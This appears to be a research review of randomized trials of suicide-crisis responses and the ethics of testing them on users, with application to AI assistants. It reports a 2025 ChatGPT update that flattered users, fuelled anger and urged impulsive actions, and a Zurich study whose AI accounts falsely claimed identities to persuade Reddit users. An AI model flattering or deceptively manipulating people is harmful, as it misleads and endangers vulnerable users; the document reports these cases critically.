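Harvard researchers planned three trials on RallyPoint, a social network for American service members and veterans. The one most similar to Koko's was for people whose posts an algorithm had flagged as worrying. According to Syfrah (2023), which reproduces the registry entry, both groups would get RallyPoint's usual response, a supportive message from a staff member with details of the Veterans Crisis Line, typically within 24 hours. One group would also see a pop-up immediately after posting, with resources and a menu of barriers to seeking help. Even if completed, the trial could not have separated the effect of addressing those barriers from the effect of hearing about help sooner.

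The trial was never completed. FindATrial's *Using social media to help reduce suicide risk among servicemembers and veterans* lists a planned enrolment of 1,000, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* lists the trial as terminated with 29 participants. It ran from November 2023 to March 2025, and the registry gives no reason for the early end. RallyPoint may have had too few flagged posts, given that Koko found 1,580 people among six weeks of sign-ups, but funding or software problems could also explain it.

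The second trial randomized the people who read distressed posts. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for Intervention 1, about half of RallyPoint's 80,000 active users were to see a flag beside such posts, with advice on what to write to the person. This trial also ended early, with 942 participants. Syfrah lists its outcomes as the number of replies, their content, and clicks on the flags. The trial didn't measure the effect on the person in distress, and could hardly have done so, because users from both arms could reply to the same post. The researchers withdrew the third trial, on stigma, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

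Studies without a control arm are easier to finish. In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, researchers messaged Chinese social media users, and 44% responded in some way. Those who went on to consult a counsellor used words about death less often in their posts over the following month, and words about the future more often. The counselling may have helped, but they might also have recovered from a bad time without it.

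A French trial may provide much better evidence. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Manon and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which nurses and psychologists talk to suicidal young people over Facebook Messenger. The trial takes people aged 18 to 25 who contact the service, have had suicidal thoughts in the past week and give consent, and assigns them to one of two arms. The control arm gets a web page of resources matched to their level of risk. In the other arm, a clinician assesses the danger, offers support and gradually encourages the person to accept ordinary care, moving to the phone as soon as there is enough trust.

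This is close to the dispute over whether an assistant should refer people elsewhere or keep talking to them, but with a nurse instead of an assistant. The main outcome, the intensity of participants' suicidal thoughts after three months, also matters to the user. Participants rate it on the Columbia scale, from 2 to 25. The researchers expect an average of 9.8 in the control arm and hope for an average two points lower in the other. They also ask about suicide attempts and will check civil registers for deaths. To limit missing answers, they send reminders and give participants a €20 voucher.

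The trial has weaknesses. Participants know which arm they are in, which may affect how they rate themselves. They must read about the study and complete several questionnaires before getting any help, so some of the most distressed may give up. The trial excluded minors, and the service runs only on Messenger, which young people in France now use less than other platforms.

It has also been slow. The project got its funding in 2018, enrolled its first participant in October 2022 and had 375 of its planned 386 participants by December 2025. Morgiève and colleagues expect to publish the first results in early 2027. AI companies have replaced their models many times since enrollment began.

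### Crisis lines and letters

Most crisis-line research observes callers without assigning them to different conditions. An exception is a trial of a workshop called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), which Madelyn Gould and four colleagues published in 2013. The American Lifeline network already planned to train its counsellors but could not train every centre at once, so the researchers used centres still waiting for training as the control group. According to the plan on Grantome, a database of research grants, they randomly assigned 18 centres to three training dates, six centres to each. All the centres would eventually receive the training.

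Researchers listened silently to 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people at 17 centres. Callers who spoke to a trained counsellor were significantly more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call, according to the abstract in *Impact of ASIST on NSPL* (Noonan, 2013), an email to trainers in Oregon. The trial randomly assigned centres to three training dates, but with only 17 centres, an unusually good one could affect the result. The trial measured how callers seemed at the end of a call, and they may have felt quite different a week later.

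The training seems to have changed surprisingly little about what counsellors did. According to SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, trained counsellors did not assess suicide risk more thoroughly than others, and were no more likely to build rapport, show empathy or let callers talk about their feelings. But Gould and her colleagues linked callers' improvement to some things the training teaches, such as exploring a person's reasons for living. A rubric that graded counsellors on empathy and risk assessment, as chatbot rubrics do, would have missed the benefit to callers.

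The trial that measured the most serious outcome, death by suicide, tested letters. MDedge's *What effect can caring message intervention have* explains that the psychiatrist Jerome Motto thought suicidal people would feel less alone if they had lasting, supportive contact that demanded nothing of them. His trial with Alan Bostrom, published in 2001, followed patients who had left a psychiatric hospital and were not continuing treatment. Randomly chosen patients received short, friendly letters over five years, and the others were not contacted. Fewer of those who received letters died by suicide, with the clearest difference in the first two years.

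This is one of very few randomized trials of a suicide prevention measure to have found fewer deaths. That makes it important, but it is hard to rely on by itself because suicides are rare even among such patients, so a few deaths can decide the result. Researchers have tried the idea many times since, and Wright, Evanson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*, write that it reduces suicide risk in people with recent suicidal thoughts or attempts. But MDedge reports that researchers studying a large programme of letters to American veterans found no association with deaths or suicide-related events, although veterans who got the letters used more outpatient mental health care. The letters may work only for people who have no other contact with care, as in the original trial, but there isn't enough evidence to tell.

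### What carries over to an AI assistant

Koko's design would suit an assistant well because everyone in crisis got the standard referral, and the trial varied only what came after it. A deployer could also assign people to arms at sign-up, as Koko did, so that they stay in the same arm when they return for another conversation.

The size of Koko's effect is less likely to carry over to AI assistants, because the most common barrier was "I just want to chat". Koko users who wanted to chat had to wait for a stranger to reply, whereas an AI assistant replies within seconds at any hour. Barrier reduction might achieve less than it did on Koko, because the assistant would have to persuade these users to leave a conversation they like for one they are afraid of.

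An assistant might also achieve more, because it can respond to each person's own objection. The Koko researchers left one common objection off their menu, people's belief that they are not really in danger and can handle things alone. The researchers could not know whether a given person was wrong about this, and a few fixed sentences contradicting that person might have seemed dismissive. An assistant can ask what has happened and adjust its advice based on the answer.

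This flexibility makes the result harder to interpret. Everyone on Koko who worried about the police read the same text. In a test of an assistant, an arm would usually be an instruction to a language model, which words each reply differently and sometimes fails to follow the instruction. It might tell a frightened user that the police never come, which is false. Researchers would have to read conversations from both arms to find out what users received, much as Gould's team listened to calls. Updating the model halfway through the test could also change both arms at once. A deployer could avoid much of this by using fixed text for the part it wants to test, but then it would learn little about free conversation.

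Detecting users in crisis is another obstacle. Koko's classifier caught 64% of crisis posts and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others, and it flagged 5.4% of the users who posted as in crisis. At the 0.15% rate that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, the same error rates would produce about 21 false alarms for each correct flag. Nearly everyone in the trial would then have no reason to contact a helpline, and averaging the results across all participants could hide a real benefit for the few who did. Deployers presumably have better classifiers by now, but they would need much better ones to select a group of participants like Koko's.

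The trials with human helpers are the hardest to apply to AI assistants. A deployer could easily instruct an assistant to explore someone's reasons for living or to send a friendly message every few months. But the callers in the ASIST trial had chosen to speak to a person, and Motto's patients knew that somebody at the hospital had thought of them. A user who knows that software sent the message may not feel less alone.

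## Is a randomized test worse than changing the product for everyone?

Koko gave its barrier reduction exchange to half of the users in crisis and learned something about whether it worked. If it had given the exchange to every user as soon as it was ready, probably few people would have minded. Many people find the test more troubling than a release to everyone, but defenders of testing think the untested release would be more troubling.

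### The argument from untested change

The best-known defence comes from Michelle Meyer, who works on research ethics at Geisinger, an American health system. Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, called the common reaction the "A/B illusion", and developed the idea with Christopher Chabris, Patrick Heck and others in later work. Applied to an assistant's crisis response, the argument goes like this:

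1. A deployer may replace its crisis response for every user overnight. Companies do this without asking users or a review board, and few people object.
2. Nobody knows whether the new response is better than the old one. It may be worse.
3. If it is worse, a full release exposes everyone in crisis to it, while a test exposes only the people in one arm.
4. The test also shows which response is worse, so the deployer can withdraw it. After a full release there is no control arm, and the harm may go unnoticed.
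5. Nobody in the test gets a response that the deployer could not have given them anyway, and nobody has less say than they would have had in a release.

It would then be inconsistent to accept the release and condemn the test.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, describe how the education company Pearson randomly assigned schools to different versions of its teaching software. Two versions showed students encouraging messages and a third showed none. People criticized the test after the press reported it, although apparently nobody had complained that the old software gave no encouragement. Students who got no messages attempted more problems, but a company that trusted its instincts might well have given the messages to everybody.

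Suppose, for illustration, that a million users are in crisis each week, and a new response leads two more in every thousand to harm themselves. Releasing it to everyone would harm 2,000 more people a week. A test that gives it to 25,000 people a week would harm 50 more, or 200 over four weeks.

Testing also does harm if the new response is better, because most users have to wait for it. If the new response prevents self-harm in two people per thousand each week, withholding it from the other 975,000 users means 1,950 more people a week harm themselves, or 7,800 over the four weeks. But a harmful release that nobody recognises as harmful could continue for a year and hurt 104,000 people. On these numbers, and assuming the test gives the correct result, the deployer would have to be about 93% sure of an improvement for an untested release to be safer.

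In the slides for a talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) wrote that organisations able to randomize "often have an ethical obligation to experiment".

### Do people dislike tests, or what is in them?

Meyer and her co-authors also wanted to know whether people in general judge this way, since public scandals show only the views of those who complain. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that the director prints it on every doctor's badge, some that he or she hangs it on a poster in every room, and some that the director randomly assigns patients to one or the other. Participants rated the badge 3.93 on average, the poster 4.35 and the test 2.74, on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

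The researchers measure these gaps with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The test scored 0.94 lower than the badge and 1.32 lower than the poster. In six of seven other areas, including genetic testing and retirement savings, the gap averaged 0.44. In the seventh, basic income, it was close to zero. Healthcare workers showed gaps of 0.86 and 0.87 in two medical scenarios.

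In the most telling scenario, each doctor at a walk-in clinic always prescribes the same blood pressure drug, and patients see whoever is free. Chance decides which drug a patient gets whether or not anybody runs a test, yet people still rated the test lower (0.64, though only 0.15 when the researchers repeated the study on another survey platform). Across four experiments whose comments the researchers analysed, 18% of people who judged a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who judged a policy for everyone made that complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either.

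In six studies of corporate experiments, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019, *Critical condition*) reached the opposite conclusion. When people found every policy in an experiment acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they disliked one of the policies, they also disliked the experiment, though somewhat less than the policy itself.

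The same three researchers also thought that Meyer's team had made a statistical mistake. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) explains it with desserts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that hands out one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody objects to experiments. The fair comparison is between a person's rating of the test and their rating of the policy they like least. When the researchers reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios this way, the aversion disappeared (3.48 for the test, 3.44 for the least-liked policy). They had to estimate the second figure by pairing ratings from different people, because each participant in the original studies had rated only one option.

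Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate two policies and a randomized test of them. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the test below their own least favourite policy, with gaps of 0.24 to 0.39. In the fifth, about self-driving cars, the test did better than the worse policy. Some participants (24%) objected to the test but to neither policy. While 44% ranked the test worst of the three options, 37% ranked it best.

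Later replications have not ended the dispute. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies that Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis published in 2023. An exact repeat of one original study found the aversion again, but six versions with different wording, participants or response options found no general aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that too many things had changed at once to tell which one mattered, and that longer questionnaires may have bored people.

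The largest later study supports a middle position. *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the trial below the option they liked least, and 6% to 35% rated it above the option they liked most. Aversion reached 0.56 in one scenario but was close to zero (0.04 to 0.12) for trials of new COVID drugs and vaccines. People may mind a test less when they can see that experts don't yet know the answer. If so, a deployer could reduce objections to a crisis test by explaining how little anyone knows about which response works.

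People's moral judgments also differ from their choices. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans how a programme should encourage low-income households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% picked a randomized test as the most moral option. When 500 other people made a choice that could affect 200 real households, 72% picked the test, as did 67% of 75 policy experts. Some of them could later earn money by predicting the results, so they had an extra reason to want the information. They were also choosing for other people, and the stakes were lower than in a crisis.

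None of these studies covered suicidal people or AI assistants. Their results make it likely that a sizeable minority would object to a crisis test even if both responses were acceptable, but they don't show whether those people would be right.

### When one of the arms is the problem

Steps 1 to 5 show at most that a test deserves the same judgement as an untested release, so anyone who accepts the release should accept the test. But one could also reject both, on the grounds that a company should not change what it tells suicidal people overnight on a hunch. Meyer and colleagues concede that it is "often perfectly reasonable" to demand consent before someone imposes an untested policy.

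Forbidding all untested changes would not work for crisis responses, because the current response is usually untested too, and some changes, such as replacing a helpline number that no longer works, must be made immediately. A more plausible rule would require outside review of any large change, such as having the assistant end conversations it used to continue, whether the deployer plans to test the change or simply release it. This would remove the inconsistency between tests and releases by holding releases to a higher standard.

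The comparison with a full release also assumes that the deployer would otherwise have released the new response. If the deployer would otherwise have changed nothing, the test exposes more people to the new response. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* describes a push in medicine for simple trials of changes that hospitals have already made somewhere or that "would be implemented anyway". The defenders' argument is strongest for such changes, but two well-known scandals did not involve changes of this kind.

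In January 2012 Facebook randomly assigned nearly 700,000 users to slightly different news feeds for a week. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, the purpose was to find out whether seeing certain emotions would lead users to express them. For one group, the software left out some friends' posts that contained positive words. For another, it left out some that contained negative words, and for control groups it left out posts at random. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts (*d* = 0.02), and their use of negative words rose by even less.

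The paper caused an outcry. *PNAS*, the journal that published it, issued an editorial expression of concern but did not retract it. The journal noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research, but said the company's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Facebook's defenders rightly point out that the ordinary feed was also an untested influence on people's moods. A common worry at the time was that friends' cheerful posts made people feel worse about their own lives, and only an experiment could find out whether this was true. The change was also mild, and Facebook could reasonably have expected a small effect. But a tiny average effect can conceal a larger one on a few people who were already depressed, and counting words is a poor way to find them. Facebook also probably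 had no plan to hide cheerful posts from everybody. The realistic alternative for users in that arm was the normal feed, so step 3 doesn't help justify what happened to them.

The other case is much harder to defend. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes randomly assigning each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. The first drew only on the post. The second also drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their old posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had persuaded people before. The researchers reported success rates of 17%, 18% and 9% respectively, against about 3% for human commenters.

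The comparison with humans was not randomized, and the researchers excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because those posts were later deleted. The ethical problems were worse. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity, a category that includes trauma counsellor, immigrant and survivor. iAfrica reported that the instructions to the models falsely stated that users had given informed consent. The forum bans undisclosed AI content. Its moderators learned of the study only after it had ended, and said they would have refused permission.

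A university ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher had checked each comment for harmful content. But Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning.

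Randomization had almost nothing to do with what was wrong here. If the team had posted only one kind of AI comment, with no comparison, the fake identities would have been just as objectionable, and posting them under every thread would have been worse. Dietvorst and colleagues' account fits this case well, since people objected to what the experiment contained. The argument from untested change doesn't justify such a test, because nobody was entitled to make the change for everyone without a test either. A deployer would be in the same position if one arm of a crisis test had the assistant claim to have survived a suicide attempt.

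### When both arms are acceptable

A critic may object that a randomized test uses people at their worst moment to produce knowledge, even if the deployer would willingly give either response to everyone and clinicians would accept either. This objection draws on Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means. But a user who gets a sound crisis response is getting help as well as supplying data. An untested release may also use people, for instance if the company makes the change to limit its legal liability.

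The objection does apply to anything a test adds only to collect data. Asking someone twice in one chat to rate their wish to die may help the researchers more than that person. Keeping people in an arm after the results show it is worse is a more serious example. An ordinary release does neither, so researchers have to justify them separately.

Others object that a test assigns users to responses deliberately. In a release, the company gives everyone the response it thinks is best, but in a test it knows that if the responses differ, some users will be randomly assigned the worse one. That would be terrible for a bereaved family to learn. Yet a family whose relative died after an untested release is no better off, and is less likely to find out that the response was at fault. If nobody knows in advance which arm is worse, a user's risk is about the same as when the company picks one response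 on a weak hunch. Deliberate assignment becomes wrong when clinicians already agree that one arm is worse, but equipoise rules out testing in that case.

The objection based on trust is stronger. Someone who confides in an assistant probably assumes the reply is meant to help them in particular. Defenders can answer that a standard helpline message isn't written for anyone in particular either. But suppose a user explains that a crisis line once sent the police to their door, and the assistant keeps recommending the line because the user's test group requires it. The test has made the assistant ignore information it would otherwise have used. A deployer can prevent this by letting the assistant depart from the assigned response when the user gives a reason, though this makes the results less clear.

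The damage done if users later learn of a secret test is harder to prevent. In the experiments whose comments Meyer and colleagues analysed, 24% of those judging a test wrote of "guinea pigs", "playing with lives" or something similar. Whether or not that is fair, people who feel this way about their own crisis chats, including people who were never in the test, may stop mentioning suicide to an assistant. This part of the objection still holds, but it is a better argument against secrecy than against randomization.

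### When the test measures the wrong thing

The last objection is that companies test changes they expect to be profitable. A defender can reply that they may also release such changes without testing them. But a company that guesses what will keep people talking will often guess wrong. If it runs a hundred tests and each time keeps the version that brings more users back, it will learn what keeps people talking, perhaps through steps so small that nobody would object to any one of them. So repeated testing with the wrong measure can do more harm than untested change.

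A company also has reasons to withhold an unwelcome result. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* found that Americans' support for policy experiments stayed high after one showed that a widely used programme didn't work, but their trust in the institutions running it fell. A company that expects the same reaction may publish only its successes, so other companies learn nothing from its failures.

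A company acting in good faith can still draw the wrong conclusion from a test, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experienced staff try the model, and then gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test. In that test, OpenAI tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. The update did well in the automated evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

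OpenAI released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which could be dangerous for someone in despair. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It later called launching the update "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

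Defenders of testing can correctly point out that the A/B test exposed only a small number of users to the flattering model, while the release exposed everyone else. This doesn't fully answer the critics. OpenAI writes that it released the model because of positive signals from users who had tried it. Without those signals, the testers' doubts might have stopped the release. Step 4 of the argument assumes that a test reveals the worse version, but this test made the worse version look better.

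The fault lay in what OpenAI measured, which a deployer can change. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good, relying on people's judgement if necessary. For a crisis response, that would mean letting clinicians who had read the conversations overrule users' ratings, which is probably right. It is less clear that clinicians should overrule a count of suicide attempts or completed helpline contacts, because they can also be wrong about what helps, as the Simon trial suggests.

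## Must users consent, and can a person in crisis do so?

A test can compare two acceptable responses and measure a sensible outcome, yet still enrol people who never agreed to take part. Koko's 2017 trial assigned users to arms as they signed up. Another Koko trial, in August and September 2022, started a public argument about enrolling people without their consent.

### Koko's second trial

Koko's software scanned platforms such as Tumblr, Discord and Telegram for more than a thousand keywords, including "depression" and "sewer-slide", a disguised spelling of "suicide". It sent people who used them to a chatbot, which presented a privacy policy and terms of service and then asked what they were struggling with. If the answer suggested a risk of self-harm, the software randomly assigned the person to one of two groups. The control group got the number of a crisis hotline. The other group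 got a one-minute safety-planning exercise, with pictures of a cat and a dog, in which users named their triggers, ways of coping and people they could talk to. At the end, they received a plan to save as a screenshot and details of a hotline.

*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reported on 374 participants aged 18 to 25. At a ten-minute follow-up, hopelessness had fallen further in the group given an exercise, and participants there were more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources Koko gave them. That is a very short follow-up, and the second result is less impressive if some people counted the plan in the exercise as a resource. Both groups were offered a hotline, but someone who quit the exercise halfway through may not have reached the page that mentioned it.

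Nobody asked these users whether they wanted to be in a study. Koko relied on their acceptance of its terms, which they gave just after its software flagged them as possibly at risk. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the trial "completely, horribly unethical" and condemned experimenting with an unproven intervention on people who might be suicidal. The lack of consent is harder to defend than the use of an unproven intervention, since a hotline number in a chat window is not well proven either.

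Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, argued that a consent form at that moment would make many people leave without getting the resources. He added that platforms normally do nothing to find out how such users fare. But he declined to say whether the participants had meaningfully consented, and when a reporter asked whether the experiment had been transparent to them, he said he needed more time to think.

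Jessica Schleider, a psychologist at Stony Brook University and a co-author, offered a different defence. She said that Koko's staff had chosen the design and collected the data, and that her laboratory had only analysed records without names.

### How the trial avoided review

Stony Brook's review board had agreed with Schleider that the university's part was not human subjects research. That conclusion depends on how the Common Rule, the main American regulation on research with people, defines a human subject. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), a human subject is a living person from whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. By Schleider's account, her team did neither. Koko did interact with the users, but the board was ruling only on the university's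 work.

The board may have applied the definition correctly, but before the trial began, apparently no independent committee considered whether it was fair to participants. Whether the Common Rule binds a company such as Koko is a separate legal question, but the university could have made a review of the whole plan a condition of analysing the data.

Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute objected that Koko had collected demographic details that might identify people. If those details could, the university was using identifiable information and did have human subjects. The risk is real, but the best-known evidence for it is a study in which 99.98% of Americans could be re-identified from 15 attributes. Koko's users reportedly gave far fewer, including their age, gender identity and sexual identity.

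Koko's other published studies had similar ethics reviews. For the 2017 trial, Jaroszewski and colleagues state that Harvard's board approved the analysis of "preexisting, anonymous data", so its approval did not cover the random assignment. They also say it is an open question how much app users should know about the possibility that a company is manipulating their experience to test it. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) evaluated three short self-help courses that people completed 6,179 times. Stony Brook's board again judged the work not to be human subjects research, this time because it was an anonymous programme evaluation. The study did not assign people at random, but one of the courses was for teenagers who had recently harmed themselves.

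### The GPT-3 messages

The Koko test that caused the greatest outcry had no published paper and no review board. In October 2022 Koko let helpers on its peer-support network draft replies with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and then edit, send or reject them. On 6 January 2023 Morris announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received support this way. He wrote that recipients had rated these messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times had halved. But he added that the approach failed "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine".

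Many readers understood this to mean that Koko had hidden the bot from distressed people and told them later. Ars Technica reported that Koko had not informed them first. Morris then said in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that the "people" were himself and his team. He said in Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) that every message written with the bot carried the words "written in collaboration with kokobot", and that users heard about the bot when they joined.

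If that is right, Koko did not deceive people in the way its first critics believed. But a label on a message is not consent, because people read it only after they have received the message. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) points out that the label also gave no details of what the bot had done. Vice found that Koko promised on its Discord page to connect users with "real people who truly get you".

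Morris also told Vice that a university would have classed the work as exempt research, since Koko collected no personal information. The Common Rule exempts some "benign behavioral interventions", but only for adults who agree beforehand. According to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), Koko's website described most of its users as adolescents, so Morris's claim is doubtful, at least under that exemption.

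The test was not good research either, because helpers decided when to use a draft. They may have used drafts on the easier posts, so the higher ratings may have little to do with GPT-3. Morris said he went public to be open about the technology. Unfortunately, the reaction may have discouraged other companies from disclosing their own tests. John Torous, a psychiatrist who criticised the test, told Gizmodo that companies in this field already tend not to publish their failed experiments.

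### Can a suicidal person decide?

Koko's critics assume that it should have asked users for consent, and that users could have given a meaningful answer. Psychiatrists usually break the capacity to decide into four abilities: understanding the information, seeing that it applies to oneself, weighing the options and stating a choice. Capacity also depends on the decision, so someone may be able to agree to answer a question tomorrow but unable to judge whether to join a complicated trial.

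Suicidal thoughts alone do not remove any of these abilities. Research on depression, much of it small, has generally found that outpatients can decide about joining a study, while severely ill inpatients more often have trouble, especially in seeing how the information applies to them. Researchers also regularly enrol suicidal people who give consent. The Dutch helpline trial obtained consent from people who had just scored as severe on its self-test. *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* enrolled 51 adolescents aged 14 to 18 with recent suicidal thoughts and randomly assigned them to single-session interventions. But completing a consent form doesn't show that a person understood it, and these participants had all been willing to join a study.

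No study seems to have measured people's capacity to consent during a crisis chat, where there are reasons to expect more problems. Some users will be drunk. A person who expects to be dead by morning has little reason to weigh a risk that is weeks away. Others may worry that the assistant will stop helping if they refuse, so their agreement would not be fully free.

A cautious conclusion is that consent given during a crisis can support small, simple requests but is a poor basis for a test with serious risks, where consent matters most. It would be wrong to conclude that suicidal people can't consent at all, because that would exclude them from research meant for them and treat a very large group of adults as incompetent because of one symptom.

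### Terms of service

Agreement to terms of service mainly protects the deployer. Researchers find it very attractive because the trial loses no participants and it introduces almost no bias.

Accepting a service's general terms falls well short of informed consent. Under the Common Rule, researchers must begin with a short account of the main reasons for and against taking part. They must explain the purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, give a contact for questions, and state that refusing brings no penalty or loss of benefits. They must also give the person enough time to consider. General terms written before anyone planned the trial contain none of its details, and a user can refuse them only by giving up the service.

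Terms of service can still warn users that the company runs experiments, and the warning is more useful if a short notice outside the legal text repeats it. But neither counts as consent to a particular test on someone in crisis.

### Asking during the crisis

Asking for consent at the moment of crisis protects people who would object to the study, if they have the capacity to decide. However, the study loses people who are too distressed to read the request, and some of them may leave without seeing a helpline number.

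Morris's argument about the consent form is strongest when users must complete the form before getting help. In Koko's 2017 trial, everyone saw the crisis resources before the bot began the extra exchange that the trial was testing. A deployer could likewise give its standard crisis response first, and then ask whether the user would like to try an extra exercise as part of a study. Asking afterwards doesn't work when the study is testing the first response, because the user has already seen it by the time they answer.

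Asking for consent during the crisis also changes who is in the trial. Suppose 40% of users agree, and a new reply raises helpline contact among them by 4 percentage points. Among the other 60%, who have less patience for long messages, it would lower contact by 2 points. The trial correctly finds a 4-point gain for its participants, but if the deployer then gives the reply to everyone, contact rises by only 0.4 points (1.6 points gained, less 1.2 lost). Random assignment makes the comparison fair among those who agreed, but it doesn't show how the reply affects those who didn't.

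### Asking beforehand

A deployer could instead ask all adult users, when they are not in crisis, whether they would join studies of how the assistant responds to distress. To ask honestly, the deployer would have to tell them that the assistant might answer them differently during a crisis, and that the type of response would be chosen at random.

Researchers already do something similar with people at known risk. In *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people*, the participants were at risk of self-harm. At a compulsory safety briefing, researchers told them they would be randomly assigned to get the robot, called Purrble, either immediately or after week 13. Each participant made a safety plan with a trained researcher before learning which group they were in, and nobody had to make a decision about research while in acute danger.

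Such volunteers can think about the request, ask someone else's opinion and change their minds later. The method misses people who ignore the invitation, distrust the company or can't imagine ever being suicidal. Researchers may also screen out the people the study is about. *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Mobile App–Based TEAM-CBT* describes an app study that excluded 207 of 515 applicants (40.2%) for suicidal thoughts, suicidal urges or past suicide attempts. Even after this screening, 12 of the 290 people who used the app reported some thoughts of death or self-harm when they began.

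Advance consent may be impossible for a small service. If only 1% of Koko's users had volunteered, a trial of 374 people would have shrunk to about four. The largest deployers can't easily claim that asking first would leave them with too few participants. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users volunteered, and OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% held for them, about 13,500 volunteers would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The results might still not apply to everybody, because volunteers might trust the assistant more and have more people around them than other users do.

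Consent may mean little months later if the user has forgotten giving it. The deployer should therefore remind volunteers from time to time that they agreed to take part. Withdrawing should be easy, even during a crisis. For example, a user could tell the assistant to stop.

### Assigning first and asking afterwards

In 1979 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed that researchers assign patients at random before asking for consent. In the simplest version, they then ask only the people assigned to the new treatment whether they want it. The control group gets usual care and may never hear of the study.

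In the Simon trial of outreach to suicidal outpatients, the researchers assigned patients to arms and then offered those in the two programme arms care management or skills training, which they could turn down. This spared patients in the control arm from hearing about extra help and then not getting it, which might have upset them and might also have affected the result.

This design lets people decline a new intervention but not the research itself, since the analysis counts everybody, including those who decline. Counting everybody keeps the arms comparable, but it also makes the measured effect smaller. If 39% of patients took up a programme, as with the skills training, and it helped 10 more people in every hundred who accepted it but did nothing for the rest, the trial would find a difference of only 3.9 people per hundred.

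The control group still hasn't agreed to anything, so researchers usually need a review board's permission to use its data. The design also doesn't work for testing wording, because users can't decline a sentence they have already read.

### When a board may waive consent

Under the Common Rule, a board may let researchers proceed without consent if it finds that the study meets five conditions. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, has adopted the same five, as Ropes & Gray's *Inching Toward Harmonization* (2024) explains. A board might apply them to two possible tests like this:

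| Condition | Two wordings of a referral | Dropping a refused referral, or asking why |
|---|---|---|
| The research involves no more than minimal risk | Likely, if both wordings give the number | Doubtful |
| It could not practicably go ahead without the waiver | Arguable | Arguable |
| If it uses identifiable information, it could not practicably use anonymous information | Easily avoided if the crisis line reports only totals for each arm | Next-day questions need an account to go to |
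| The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare | Likely, if clinicians accept both | Depends on safeguards for users in immediate danger |
| Participants get further information afterwards, where appropriate | Feasible | Feasible |

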